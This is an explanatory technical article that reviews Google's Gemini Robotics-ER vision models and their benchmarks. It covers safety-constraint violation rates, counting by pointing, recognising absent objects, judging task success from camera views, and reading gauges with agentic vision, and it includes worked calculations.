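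In September 2025 the best model broke the rule in 38.6% of cases and the worst in 75%. With 164 cases, the margin of error on the best score is about 7 points, so even at the low end of that range the best model would break the rule in almost a third of cases. The models made the most errors on rules about the type and shape of the gripper.

The violation rate measures only one kind of mistake. A model that never pointed at anything would break no rules but would be useless, so a low rate is good only if the model still finds the objects it is allowed to pick up. A smaller problem is that the use of boxes can inflate the rate, because a point on a permitted cup in front of a forbidden crate may fall inside the crate's box and count as a violation.

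On the April chart, ER 1.6 beat Gemini 3.0 Flash on points but not on boxes, and both were very accurate in text. The chart's axis label, "Violation rate (%)", is almost certainly a mistake. The groups of bars are titled "Text Accuracy", "Point Accuracy" and "BBox Accuracy", which suggests that the bars show the share of answers that followed the rule.

Part of the reason a model follows the same rule better with points than with boxes could be that a box is harder to get right. The usual score for a box is intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes by the total area they cover. Tests often require at least 0.5. If a box around the 80 mm mug is the right size but 20 mm too far right and 20 mm too low, it scores only 0.39, although its centre is still on the mug. Zhou and colleagues show the effect on a standard set of object descriptions, where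 an open model from Alibaba scored 92.7% for its boxes under the usual rule and 95.4% when only the centre of each box had to be in the right place. Graesser and Xu do not say how boxes were scored in the safety test, so this can't fully explain the result.

Training may be another reason. Jindal and colleagues also trained models on examples of safety rules, with written reasoning before each answer, and these models then beat every leading model on the constraints test, where models answer with points. If Google trained ER 1.6 in a similar way, one would expect a clear gain on points and less benefit for boxes. Google does not say in the post whether it did.

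Since both models did so well in text, a developer could first ask for a written verdict on each object, then request a point only for those that pass. The model would still have to guess the weight of a closed box, so the robot also needs a force sensor in its arm that stops the lift if the load is too heavy.

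## Counting objects and recognising when they are absent

To count the pliers on a workbench, a model has to find every pair without marking anything else. If there are no pliers, it should not mark anything.

### Counting by pointing

In point-to-count, a model writes a point for each object before it gives the total, rather than giving the total straight away. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026), a paper on training models to answer this way, includes a sample answer for a photograph of people. The answer lists four numbered pairs of coordinates, then the total, 4.

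Pointing to objects before counting them replaces one difficult judgement with several easier ones. The model has to locate each object, and the points it has already written help it keep track. The answer is also easier to check, because a developer can draw the points on the picture and see which pair of pliers the model missed, which a count alone would not show.

Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Molmo and PixMo*, trained versions of the open model Molmo-7B-D to count in different ways. The version that pointed first got the total right on 86.3% of photographs, compared with 80.2% for one that gave only a number. A version that gave the number first and pointed afterwards scored 77.6%, so the points seem to help only if they come before the total. Longer answers alone don't explain the gain, because a version trained with points in random places scored 76.3%.

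Pointing first can make counting less accurate in models that have not learned to do it. Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Getting to the Point*, asked five open models to count 10 to 18 shapes. All five were less accurate when told to point first, and InternVL3.5 fell from 47% to 24%. The researchers then trained InternVL3.5 on pictures of one to nine shapes and tested it on 10 to 18. It scored 97% when trained to point first, compared with 46% when trained to give only the total.

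The trained models took their totals almost entirely from the points. When Alghisi and colleagues supplied the correct points but replaced the picture with a black one, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. When they removed one of the points, accuracy fell by more than 80 percentage points.

Some models also miscounted their own points. Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave the right total for 46% of the pictures with larger counts, but a program that counted the model's points was right for 95%. The ER models return points as a list, so a developer can also count them with a program.

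### PixMo Count

Google tests point-to-count on PixMo Count, a set of web photographs that Deitke and colleagues published with their model. They ran an object detector on the photographs, chose the kind of object it found most often in each one, and checked a sample by hand. The test set has 540 photographs, each showing 2 to 10 of the chosen object. Only the exact total is correct, so when there are 10 objects, an answer of 9 is as wrong as an answer of 2. Where the points fall does not affect the score.

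The table gives Google's percentage scores from *Gemini Robotics 1.5* and its scores on the counting questions in Point-Bench, which a model answers by giving the points themselves.

| Model | PixMo Count | Point-Bench, counting |
|---|---|---|
| ER 1.5, thinking | 80.0 | 86.8 |
| ER 1.5, no thinking | 65.0 | 86.8 |
| Original ER | 60.0 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.0 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5 | 73.0 | 53.7 |

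Thinking adds 15 points to ER 1.5's score on PixMo Count but nothing on Point-Bench, possibly because Point-Bench requires the model to locate every object whether or not it thinks first. On PixMo Count, without thinking, it may state a number without locating the objects. GPT-5 is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro at counting but far behind at pointing, so a model can often count correctly without pointing well.

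The PixMo Count scores are all whole numbers, but a single run on 540 photographs could not produce exactly 76.0%. Unless Google rounded the scores, it probably used a sample of about 100 photographs. With a sample that size, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so ER 1.5's four-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily be chance.

Google's Point-Bench scores for counting look too high. *MolmoPoint* (2026), a paper introducing another pointing model, quotes the benchmark's public leaderboard, where ER 1.5 scores 68.5% on counting and humans score 95.6%. In the other four categories, Google's figures for ER 1.5 are within two percentage points of the leaderboard's. The most likely explanation for the difference in counting is that Google measured the share of points that landed inside a mask, while the leaderboard used the stricter rule from *PointArena*, which allows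 no missing or extra points. If so, ER 1.5 answered only about two-thirds of the counting questions completely correctly.

Google published only a combined pointing and counting score for ER 1.6, which was 80%. The three spatial benchmarks that Hansen and Xu list for ER 2 don't include counting, so they don't show whether counting has improved since ER 1.6.

### The tool-bench example

Graesser and Xu illustrate counting with a picture of jumbled tools. They asked each model to point to several kinds of tool, including a wheelbarrow and a Ryobi drill, which were not in the picture. ER 1.6 correctly marked two hammers, one pair of scissors, one paintbrush and six pairs of pliers. It also marked the garden tools, and did not point to either of the missing items.

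ER 1.5 miscounted the hammers and paintbrushes, missed the scissors, pointed imprecisely at the pliers and marked a wheelbarrow that did not exist. Gemini 3.0 Flash came close to ER 1.6 but did not handle the pliers as well.

Mistakes in a picture like this can be of several kinds:

- **Misses:** an object has no point, like the scissors in ER 1.5's answer.
- **Duplicates:** one object has two points.
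- **Inventions:** a point marks something that is not there, like the wheelbarrow.
- **Unclear units:** the request leaves open what counts as one object. Graesser and Xu accept either one point for the whole group of garden tools or several separate points.

Graesser and Xu do not give ER 1.5's totals, so its wrong hammer count could come from overlooking hammers, counting some twice, or pointing to hammers that weren't there. An imprecise point can cause two errors at once. If a point meant for the pliers lands on the bench beside them, the pliers are left unmarked and the bench is marked by mistake.

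Developers can prevent some of these problems with the wording of the request, for example by asking for one point on each garden tool. The sample prompt in Google's documentation is risky here because it asks for no more than 10 items. The hammers, scissors, paintbrush and pliers already add up to 10, so a model that followed the prompt could leave out all the garden tools.

The mixture of tools probably makes the picture harder than a typical PixMo Count photograph, where the question is about one kind of object. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) tested models on simple shapes and found that they had particular difficulty when a picture contained several types. According to a summary of that work in *CountVideoBench* (2026), the models counted reliably when there was only one type.

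### How a right total can hide mistakes

Suppose a picture shows six pairs of pliers. The table shows how different mistakes affect the total and the share of points inside a mask, assuming that any duplicate point also lands on the pliers.

| Mistake | Points | Total | Points inside a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| One miss | 5 | wrong | 100% |
| One duplicate | 7 | wrong | 100% |
| One invention | 7 | wrong | 86% |
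| One miss and one invention | 6 | right | 83% |
| One miss and one duplicate | 6 | right | 100% |

PixMo Count would mark the last two answers correct because the errors cancel out. Mask scoring would also give the last one full marks, since several points on the same object can each count as hits. *Spatial Action Review* (2026), a paper on auditing AI-controlled microscopes, points this out. The strict Point-Bench rule would fail all five answers.

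Errors do cancel out in practice. When Alghisi and colleagues counted the points from their trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the total was right for about 95% of the pictures, but every point was in the right place for only 88%.

### Why clutter makes counting harder

Suppose a model finds each object 97% of the time, independently of the others, and never marks one twice or invents one. Its chance of finding all of n objects is:

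0.97ⁿ

If a model finds each object 97% of the time, independently of the others, it will find all the objects in a group of six 83% of the time and in a group of twenty 54% of the time. To find all twenty 90% of the time, it would have to find each one about 99.5% of the time.

In real pictures, crowding usually also makes each object harder to find, because objects are smaller and partly hide one another. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models on photographs. The models gave the exact total 59% to 92% of the time on pictures from PixMo Count, but only 11% to 52% of the time on photographs of 8 to 80 objects. With more than 60 objects, even the best models were right only about 20% of the time.

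Jia and colleagues also let the models place numbered tags on the pictures, then compared the tags with the marked position of each object. In a photograph of 25 apples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed 24 tags, all on apples, and missed one. Misses were the main problem in crowded photographs generally. For every 100 objects, Flash-Lite missed 38 and tagged about 4 twice, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 29 and tagged about 2 twice.

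These results also show that misses are not really independent. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had independently missed each object with a probability of 29%, it would have found every object only about 7% of the time, even in photographs with just eight. But it gave the exact total for half of the crowded photographs. It probably found nearly everything in some pictures and missed many objects in others, though some apparent misses may be tags that landed too far from an object's marked centre. The 97% calculation therefore shows how small errors add up, but it can't predict a model's score.

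Placing tags clearly helped only one of the nine models on the PixMo Count photographs, and on pictures of dots, several models that point imprecisely did worse with tags. The ER models were specially trained to point, so they may benefit more, but Jia and colleagues did not test them.

Two obvious remedies also made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite less accurate. Asking it to check for untagged objects lowered its accuracy from 45.5% to 39.9%, because it tended to make a new estimate instead of looking again. Splitting the crowded photographs into four overlapping parts reduced its accuracy to 3%, partly because it counted objects at the borders twice. A developer who crops a cluttered bench into sections should therefore remove duplicates before adding up the counts.

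### Absent objects

PixMo Count doesn't test whether a model recognises that an object is absent, because every test photograph contains at least two of the objects to be counted. According to *VIRO* (2026), conventional tests of finding objects from descriptions also assume that the object is present, whereas a robot searching a building will mostly see images without it. It is also normal for people to request objects that aren't there. *VLN-NF* (2026), which tests robot navigation with such requests, cites a study in which people misremembered where an object was about once in seven attempts.

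A request to point to the wheelbarrow implies that there is one, and a model may accept this even when there isn't. In *Grounding the Ungroundable*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with a second model that checks whether the object is present without seeing the first model's answer. On VistaQA, a benchmark in which 27% of the questions ask about something absent, their system of open models scored 54.65. The best published system, which used GPT-5.4-Thinking, scored 45.53. Most of the gain came from the questions about absent objects. A developer could try something similar by asking whether there is a wheelbarrow in the picture before asking where it is.

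If the orchestrator reports an object that isn't there, the VLA may not detect the error. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a test in which a VLA was told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing that had been removed from the scene. The robot still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper. On a crowded bench, that movement could knock something over. If the orchestrator counts an object twice, it can also waste time by sending the arm back to a place it has just cleared.

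Missing an object can make a robot stop too early. One of the tasks in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* is to pack five gifts into a bag. If the orchestrator finds only four and plans one step for each, the robot will stop with a gift still on the table.

The orchestrator can reduce this risk by looking at a new picture after each gift and continuing until it finds no more. Moving one gift may reveal another, and the model may find a gift it missed the first time. If misses on two looks were independent, a model that finds each object 97% of the time would find all twenty objects within two looks about 98% of the time. In practice, it may well miss the same half-hidden object twice.

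With this approach, the robot must recognise when no gifts are left in order to stop at the right time. If the model misses the last gift, the robot still stops too early, and if it keeps detecting gifts that aren't there, the arm keeps reaching towards an empty table. There may also be gifts elsewhere in the room that the picture doesn't show, so *VLN-NF* requires a robot to explore the area before reporting that an object is absent.

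## Success detection: judging whether a task is done

Success detection is a yes-or-no check that a model makes from images and an instruction, such as whether the last gift is in the bag. A model can also estimate progress, or how much of the task the robot has completed, and find the moment when something happened, such as a cup becoming full. Google's *Video understanding*, a documentation page for ER 2, has a sample prompt for each. To estimate progress, the model picks one of five brackets, from 0–20% to 80–100%, for the last frame of a video. To find a moment, it gives the time in seconds when the task was completed, or "null" if it never was.

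For the instruction to put the blue pen into the black holder, sensible answers for three short videos might be:

| What the video shows | Success | Progress | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pen drops into the holder after 7 seconds | yes | 80–100% | 7.0 s |
| The video ends with the pen just above the holder | no | 80–100% | null |
| The pen slips out of the gripper and rolls away | no | 0–20% | null |

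The top progress bracket covers both a finished task and a nearly finished one, so it can't replace a yes-or-no answer. Percentages also depend on convention. In the scoring rules for Google's robot trials, picking up an object that belongs in a bag is worth 0.2 for a yellow block, 0.25 for a stress ball and 0.3 for a cube.

Even a yes-or-no answer can be debatable. An instruction to put a packet "next to" a bowl doesn't specify how close it must be. Benchmarks tend to exclude such cases. Three of the sources in FailBench, the benchmark from Navasardyan and colleagues, had a middle category such as "suboptimal" or "partial progress", and the researchers left those attempts out. A working robot has to judge such attempts too, so its detector may do worse than its benchmark score.

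### Why one camera may not be enough

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* illustrates the need for several cameras with a task in which a robot moves an orange packet of biscuits from a basket to a shelf, next to a blue bowl. No single camera provides enough information to tell whether the robot has succeeded. The model has to detect that the packet has left the basket, is resting on the shelf rather than hanging from the gripper, and is beside the right bowl. The robot's arm may block the packet from a camera that has a good view of the bowl.

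*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the viewpoint matters. In a simulator, a robot arm tried to stack one cube on another or put a cube in a tray. The researchers rendered each of 348 end states from four cameras, so the pictures of a given attempt differed only in viewpoint.

Which camera view misled the models depended on what had gone wrong. They most often accepted a cube still hanging in the gripper as a success when they saw it from an oblique angle. When the cube was lying on the table behind its goal, the low front camera misled them. A pen that has fallen behind its holder would probably look fine from the front for the same reason.

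A further test used the low front camera and the tray, which has a rim 20 mm above its floor. Qwen3.8-27B, an open general-purpose model, judged the attempts. When the robot held the cube with its bottom above the rim, the model correctly rejected all 160 attempts. When the bottom was below the rim, which could hide the gap under the cube, the model accepted 148 of 160 attempts as successes.

An overhead camera would not necessarily solve this. To a camera 0.8 m above the table, a 40 mm cube looks only about 2% larger when the gripper holds it 15 mm higher. A wrist camera might be more useful, since it could show the gripper's fingers still closed around the cube.

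To combine images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera, a model has to match the objects in the two images. The overhead camera stays still, but the wrist camera moves with the arm, so the pen holder changes size and position in the wrist image even though nobody has touched it. The images also have to come from the same moment. If the wrist image is a second old, it may show the pen in the gripper while the overhead image shows it in the holder.

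The model then has to reconcile camera views that seem to disagree. In one FailBench recording, a robot tried to put grapes in a box but its gripper never closed. From one camera the grapes appeared to be in the gripper, while the other two showed them still on the table. Gemma 4 31B, Google's open model, received all three views and still judged the attempt a success.

Following the majority of cameras would have given the right answer for the grapes, but it could fail for the cube in the tray, where perhaps only one camera shows the gap. A good detector has to work out which camera can show the decisive detail and give that view more weight.

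Extra views don't guarantee a better score. Gemini 3.0 Flash's balanced accuracy in FailBench averages about 0.73 on the six sources with several views and 0.80 on the seven with one view. These averages leave out a source that contains only failures. The tasks probably explain more of the difference than the number of cameras does, because the multi-view sources include some of the hardest tasks, such as assembling small parts.

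Removing irrelevant parts of the picture can help. Navasardyan and colleagues had Flash look at four frames, draw a box around the area that would show whether the task was done, and then judge the attempt from the cropped video. They cropped the fixed-camera views but not the wrist views. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 right ones wrong, presumably in part because the crop sometimes removed something important.

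### Offline and real-time tests

Google tested ER 1.5's success detection in two ways. In the offline test, the model had unlimited time to answer. The videos came from a mixture of robots and camera positions.

The real-time test used recordings of Google's robots carrying out long tasks. Google ran the model on five frames a second and simulated the delay before each answer. For every frame, Google scored the most recent answer that would have been available by then. A model could therefore judge every frame correctly and still lose points for answering late.

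For example, a ten-second video has 50 frames at this rate. If the pen drops into the holder after seven seconds, the right answer is "no" for the first 35 frames and "yes" for the last 15. A model that takes two seconds to answer gives its first "yes" at nine seconds, so the ten frames in between still have the old "no" and count as wrong.

| Detector | Wrong frames | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every picture correctly, after 0.26 seconds | 2 | 96% |
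| Judges every picture correctly, after 2 seconds | 10 | 80% |
| Always answers "no" | 15 | 70% |

(The table treats the time before the first answer as "no" and assumes that the model can start on a new frame before it has finished the last one.)

The delay of 0.26 seconds is realistic for a small specialised model. It is the median time that Chen's open model, RoboJev, took on one Nvidia H100 processor to judge a whole attempt from ten frames and the final pictures from any extra cameras, excluding the time needed to prepare the video. RoboJev is fast partly because it gives its verdict in a single pass, without written reasoning.

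The last row of the table shows a weakness of scoring by frame. A detector that never recognises a success scores 70%, because the robot spends most of the video working on the task. Real-time scores so depend a good deal on how long the recordings run after the task is done, and are not directly comparable with offline scores.

Google's team found that models often answered so slowly that they were hard to use in real time. On a real robot, a delay in reporting failure may be worse than a delay in reporting success. If a bottle slips out of the gripper, for example, the orchestrator could spend two seconds planning as if the robot still held it.

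Longer reasoning may improve answers, but it also delays them, so the best setting for an offline test may be a poor choice for a moving robot. In Google's tests, ER 1.5 gained more from extra thinking on questions about images and videos than on pointing. The VLA can make up for some of the delay because it sometimes detects on its own that a short step is complete. In one run, its written reasoning moved from picking up a tennis ball to putting it in a bag as soon as the robot was holding the ball.

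*Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes ER 1.5's results as strong both offline and in real time, with one view and with several, but its text gives no figures for them. Graesser and Xu do not say whether the April 2026 scores came from offline or real-time tests. If the tests were offline, ER 1.6 would probably be less accurate on a robot that needs answers in real time.

### False successes and false failures

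A detector can err by accepting an attempt that failed (a false success) or by rejecting one that succeeded (a false failure).

The models that Navasardyan and colleagues examined tend to judge failed attempts successful. The researchers read Gemma 4 31B's written reasoning and found that it often mentioned a problem, but the model still judged the attempt successful. In one case the reasoning included the question of whether a toy was in the drawer or only at its edge, left it unanswered, and concluded that the robot had succeeded. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, but the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it.

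The researchers picked these examples by hand from one model, so they don't show how common the problem is. Some evidence on Gemini 3.0 Flash comes from 30 kitchen recordings, all of failures. It recognised only 40% of them in the main test and 57% in a later run. The difference between the runs shows how little 30 recordings can establish, but both results are poor for a model that led the benchmark overall.

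Gemma's errors don't seem to be simply due to too little reasoning. Its reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. This doesn't mean that longer reasoning causes mistakes, since models tend to write more about difficult cases.

Some specialised detectors have the opposite bias and reject too many successes. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, recognised all 30 failures in one FailBench source but rejected 28 of the 30 successes. Its developers had reported 80.6% accuracy, but almost 80% of the attempts in their test were failures, so a model could have got nearly the same score by rejecting everything.

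### What a check is worth over ten steps

How much a robot gains from a success detector depends on how often the detector accepts failures, how often it rejects successes, and how often the robot's attempts succeed. A simple calculation shows how these rates combine. It assumes that each attempt at a step, including retries, has an independent 80% chance of success, that the robot retries whenever the detector rejects an attempt, and that the detector is equally accurate on successes and failures.

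With a detector that is right 84% of the time, 1,000 attempts would on average turn out like this:

| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 800 successes | 672 | 128 |
| 200 failures | 32 | 168 |

The detector accepts 704 attempts, and 672 of those really are successes. When it declares a step done, it is therefore right 95.5% of the time. In general, if p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and a is the detector's accuracy, the chance that a step declared done really is done is:

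p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a))

The result is higher than the detector's accuracy because most attempts succeed, which leaves few failures for the detector to accept by mistake. With a detector that is 90% accurate, the result is 97.3%.

Small differences add up over a long task. If a task has ten steps and all of them have to be right, the chance of finishing correctly is the single-step figure to the power of ten:

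| | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 80% | 11% |
| 84% detector | 95.5% | 63% |
| 90% detector | 97.3% | 76% |

Even the weaker detector makes the robot almost six times as likely to complete the whole task, though the robot has to make more attempts, about 14 on average for ten steps. To finish all ten correctly 90% of the time, the robot would need a detector that is right about 96% of the time.

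The benefit is much smaller for a robot that usually fails. If a step succeeds only 30% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 700 failures, and the 84% detector marks 112 of them as done, along with 252 successes. Its "done" verdicts are right only 69% of the time, so a detector that is quite trustworthy on an easy task can be unreliable on a hard one.

These figures are illustrative. The accuracies of 84% and 90% are ER 1.6's multi-view and single-view scores from April, but Google has not published a breakdown by successes and failures. The breakdown matters because, if 80% of the examples in a test are successes, a model can score 84% by accepting every success and catching only one failure in five. On the robot in the example, its "done" reports would be correct 83% of the time, and the chance of completing ten steps would be 16% instead of 63%.

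### When a retry does damage

The calculation treats a needless retry as a new attempt at the step, with the usual chance of success. In practice, the result depends on the task. If the pen is already in the holder, a VLA may leave it there, or it may lift the pen out and drop it on the table, which the next attempt can fix. Some mistakes are permanent, such as pouring more coffee into a full cup.

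The table shows the chance of completing ten steps in each case, again with an 80% chance of success per attempt.

| Effect of a needless retry | 84% detector | 90% detector |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the finished work alone | 68% | 78% |
| Starts again with the usual chance | 63% | 76% |
| Undoes the work, but a later attempt can redo it | 47% | 68% |
| Ruins the work for good | 12% | 27% |

A robot with no check would complete all ten steps 11% of the time, and the 84% detector barely improves on that when a needless retry ruins the work. The detector catches most failed steps, but the needless retries it triggers ruin nearly as many finished steps as the warranted retries fix.

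This affects how strict a detector should be. A lenient detector that accepts 96% of successes and rejects 72% of failures has a balanced accuracy of 84%. So does a strict one that accepts 72% of successes and rejects 96% of failures.

| | Retries start again | Needless retries ruin the work |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient detector | 49% | 34% |
| Strict detector | 87% | 3% |

The strict detector is the better choice for the pen, even though it wastes some effort. The lenient one is better for the coffee, though neither is good. Developers usually can't tell from published accuracy scores whether a model is strict or lenient.

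Some models let the developer adjust the balance. Chen's model returns a probability of success, so a developer can require 90% before the robot goes on, or settle for 50%. If a model returns only "yes" or "no", the developer could get a similar effect by asking several times and requiring every answer to be "yes", though this would do little about a gap that the camera can't see.

### How a better robot can be harder to check

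The retry calculation also assumes the detector's accuracy stays the same when the robot improves. Guan and colleagues found a case where it changed. They trained the simulated robot to put the cube in the tray, using only attempts the simulator had confirmed as successes. Qwen3.8-27B judged the attempts from the low front camera, but its verdicts weren't used in the training.

| | Untrained robot | Trained robot |
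|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended with the cube still in the gripper, above the tray floor | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of those failures that the model accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted failures of this kind, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The judge stayed the same, but after training a larger share of the failures had the cube below the rim, where the camera could miss the gap.

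The trained robot still had fewer than a fifth as many of these undetected failures as the untrained one. But a developer who had measured the detector on the untrained robot would have expected it to miss about 31% of the trained robot's failures, or roughly 0.5% of all attempts, rather than the actual 0.9%.

The effect may be weaker or stronger elsewhere. The researchers tested one judge, with one camera, on a simple scripted controller in a simulator, and only 175 of these failures remained after training. Part of the increase also came from how the researchers updated the controller. When they updated it using every attempt, good or bad, the share of failures that the model accepted still rose to 41.4%.

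After improving a robot, it is worth retesting the detector on the failures the robot now makes. Moving the camera could matter as much as changing the model. For a robot that succeeds 80% of the time and a detector that never rejects a success, a "done" verdict would be right every time if all failures looked like the cubes above the rim, but only 81% of the time if they all looked like the cubes below it.

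### From still images to video

According to Hansen and Xu, ER 2 judges success from raw video so that it can catch spills, slips and misalignments while the robot is still working. A final photograph might show a cup in the right place but not the coffee the robot spilled on the way. A light bulb that needs another half-turn also looks much like a tight one, but a video could show whether it was still turning when the robot let go.

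Video isn't always necessary, though. Two of the FailBench sources contain only pictures from the start and end of each attempt, and Flash scored 0.84 and 0.79 on them, slightly above its overall average. Success in those tasks mostly depends on where an object ends up, which a still picture can show.

Even video is not always enough. On recordings of a robot assembling small parts, Flash had video from three cameras and scored only 0.60, where guessing would score 0.50. No other model did better. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that the difference between a fully inserted peg and one that stopped just short may cover only a few dozen pixels. A force sensor might detect it more easily, but the benchmark used only the images, even though several of its sources had also recorded force or sound.

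Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 had the highest accuracy in their success-detection tests on images and video. They give more detail on the two related skills.

On progress classification, ER 2 put 57.4% of video frames in the correct one of the five brackets, ahead of earlier Gemini Robotics-ER models and the competitors that Google tested. Random guessing would get 20%. Near misses and large errors count the same in this score. If the true progress is 41%, an estimate of 39% is marked wrong, and so is an estimate of 5%. A model that was always off by exactly ten percentage points, in either direction, would score about 60% if the frames were spread evenly over the task. ER 2's result could therefore come from fairly good estimates with many near misses, or from a mixture of exact answers and bad ones.

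The size of an error matters to an orchestrator because confusing 30% with 50% rarely changes what the robot should do next, but mistaking 50% for 90% could make it prepare for the next step too soon. To tell these cases apart, readers would need Google to publish how far off the wrong answers were.

On moment finding, ER 2 scored 91.3%, with a mean error of 0.96 seconds, or about five frames at five frames a second. Hansen and Xu do not explain how close an answer has to be to count as correct, so the error in seconds is easier to interpret than the score. An error of that size hardly matters when a pen is dropping into a holder. But if a robot is pouring coffee at 30 ml a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late adds about 29 ml, which could make a nearly full cup overflow. Because 0.96 seconds is an average, some errors must be larger.

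Finding a moment in a recording may also be easier than recognising it live. In Google's sample code, the model receives the whole video, so it can use what happens afterwards, such as the coffee level staying still after pouring stops. A robot deciding when to stop pouring has only the frames up to that point, and it has to wait for the model's answer.

Hansen and Xu say that ER 2 comes close to much larger models on moment finding while running four times as fast, and that robots need an answer in under a second to operate safely. But in the model card, Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport. A developer whose robot pours hot drinks near people would still need a separate way to stop the arm.

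## Reading instruments: several skills in one task

To read a pressure gauge, a model has to find the needle and the tick marks, match the marks to the printed numbers, read the unit, allow for the camera's angle, and then do some arithmetic. A mistake at any stage can make the reading wrong.

Some instruments have several needles, and each one affects how to read the others. Google's developer documentation gives 12 hours and 44 minutes as the sample output for a photograph of a clock. At that time the hour hand is nearly three-quarters of the way from 12 to 1, so a model that took the nearest number would answer 1:44. Many water meters pose the same problem because they have a small dial for each decimal place. If a needle is almost on 5, the next dial determines whether the digit is 4 or 5.

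Outside research suggests that models find it harder to read an instrument's value than to identify its unit. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), by the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, introduced MeasureBench, a benchmark that includes 1,272 real images of 26 types of instrument. The best of 18 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the right unit for 96.2% of these images but the right value for only 30.7%. It scored 80.2% on digital displays, 31.5% on dials and 21.9% on linear scales such as rulers. On instruments that combine several kinds of display, such as complex water meters, it scored 3.8%, or four out of 104.

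The models could read printed text but often misjudged the needle's position on its scale. Longer reasoning hardly helped. One model was strongly biased toward answering "10:10" on pictures of clocks, the time most watches show in advertisements.

### Agentic vision step by step

Doshi (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, describes agentic vision as a loop. The model plans what to do, runs Python code that changes or analyses the picture, and looks at the result before it answers. For a gauge, the process that Graesser and Xu describe works roughly like this:

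1. **Zoom:** the model crops the picture around the gauge, so that the needle and tick marks are larger.
2. **Point:** it marks the places it needs to measure. On a dial, these could be the centre, the two ends of the scale and the tip of the needle.
3. **Calculate:** it runs code to work out how far along the scale the needle is.
4. **Interpret:** it uses general knowledge to turn that proportion into a reading with the right unit.

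Language models often make mistakes in calculations with several steps. Doing the arithmetic in code makes it reliable, but can't correct a point that the model has put in the wrong place.

The calculation is simplest for a sight glass, a small window or tube that shows the level of liquid in a machine. Google's sample prompt has the model locate the top of the window, the bottom and the surface of the liquid. If their vertical coordinates are 200, 800 and 350, the glass is (800 − 350) / (800 − 200) = 75% full.

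Developers have to switch on code execution to get all this. Google's clock example for ER 1.6 includes a prompt to zoom or crop if necessary but leaves code execution off. The gauge example in Google's *Agentic vision*, a later page for ER 2, switches it on. Asking for the calculation explicitly can also help. When Doshi introduced the feature in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash zoomed in on small details by itself but needed a prompt to do visual maths.

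### A dial worked through with numbers

Suppose a gauge runs from 0 to 10 bar and the model has cropped the picture to a square. It returns these points, in the usual format with the vertical coordinate first:

| Point | Coordinates | Angle, clockwise from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the dial | [500, 500] | |
| Zero mark | [712, 288] | −135° |
| 10-bar mark | [712, 712] | 135° |
| Tip of the needle | [260, 680] | 36.9° |

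The tip of the needle is 180 units to the right of the centre and 240 above it, so its angle is arctan(180 / 240) = 36.9°. The whole scale covers 270°, and the needle is 36.9 + 135 = 171.9° past zero. The reading is:

10 bar × 171.9 / 270 = 6.37 bar

If the model places the tip 10 units too far to one side of the needle, the angle changes by 1.9° and the reading by 0.07 bar. An error along the needle's length doesn't change the reading. A misplaced centre can change it more because all three angles depend on the centre. Placing the centre 10 units too far to the right lowers the reading by 0.11 bar.

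Zooming in reduces these errors. If the gauge was a fifth as wide in the original picture, the tip was 60 units from the centre instead of 300. The same 10-unit error would then change the angle by 9.5° and the reading by 0.35 bar.

The camera's angle can make the reading wrong even when every point is placed correctly. From 40° to one side, the round dial looks like an ellipse about 77% as wide as it is high, and the formula gives 6.05 bar instead of 6.37. Code can correct this by stretching the picture until the dial is round. Another solution is to measure from the nearest numbered marks. Measuring between the 6 and 7 marks in the same picture gives 6.34 bar, because the distortion changes little over such a short arc.

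Stretching doesn't remove parallax, though. The needle is slightly in front of the scale, so from the side its tip can appear next to the wrong mark.

(If the program forgets to convert the coordinates to pixels, a 16:9 picture of this gauge gives 5.76 bar.)

### What the chart isolates

Google published a separate chart for instrument reading, which adds one score without agentic vision for ER 1.6. Its four bars can be read as three steps:

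| Step | Gain | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| ER 1.5 (23%) to Gemini 3.0 Flash (67%) | 44 points | A newer generation of Gemini, and a general model instead of a robotics one |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (67%) to ER 1.6 (86%) | 19 points | Robotics training, and possibly a different parent model |
| ER 1.6 (86%) to ER 1.6 with agentic vision (93%) | 7 points | Only the tool |

The last step is the cleanest comparison because the model is the same. Letting it enlarge the gauge and do the arithmetic in code halves its failure rate, from 14% to 7%.

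The gain depends partly on the model, which has to crop the right area and put the points in the right places. The blog Tech Trends reports a score of 72% for Gemini 3.0 Flash with agentic vision. If that figure is right, agentic vision added five points to Flash's score, and ER 1.6 scored higher without it than Flash did with it. Better access to zooming and code would then explain little of ER 1.6's lead.

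### How close is close enough

Graesser and Xu do not say how large an error Google allowed in a correct reading. For comparison, MeasureBench's annotators recorded a range of acceptable values for each picture, such as 64 ± 2 psi for one pressure gauge, and a fully correct answer also needed the right unit.

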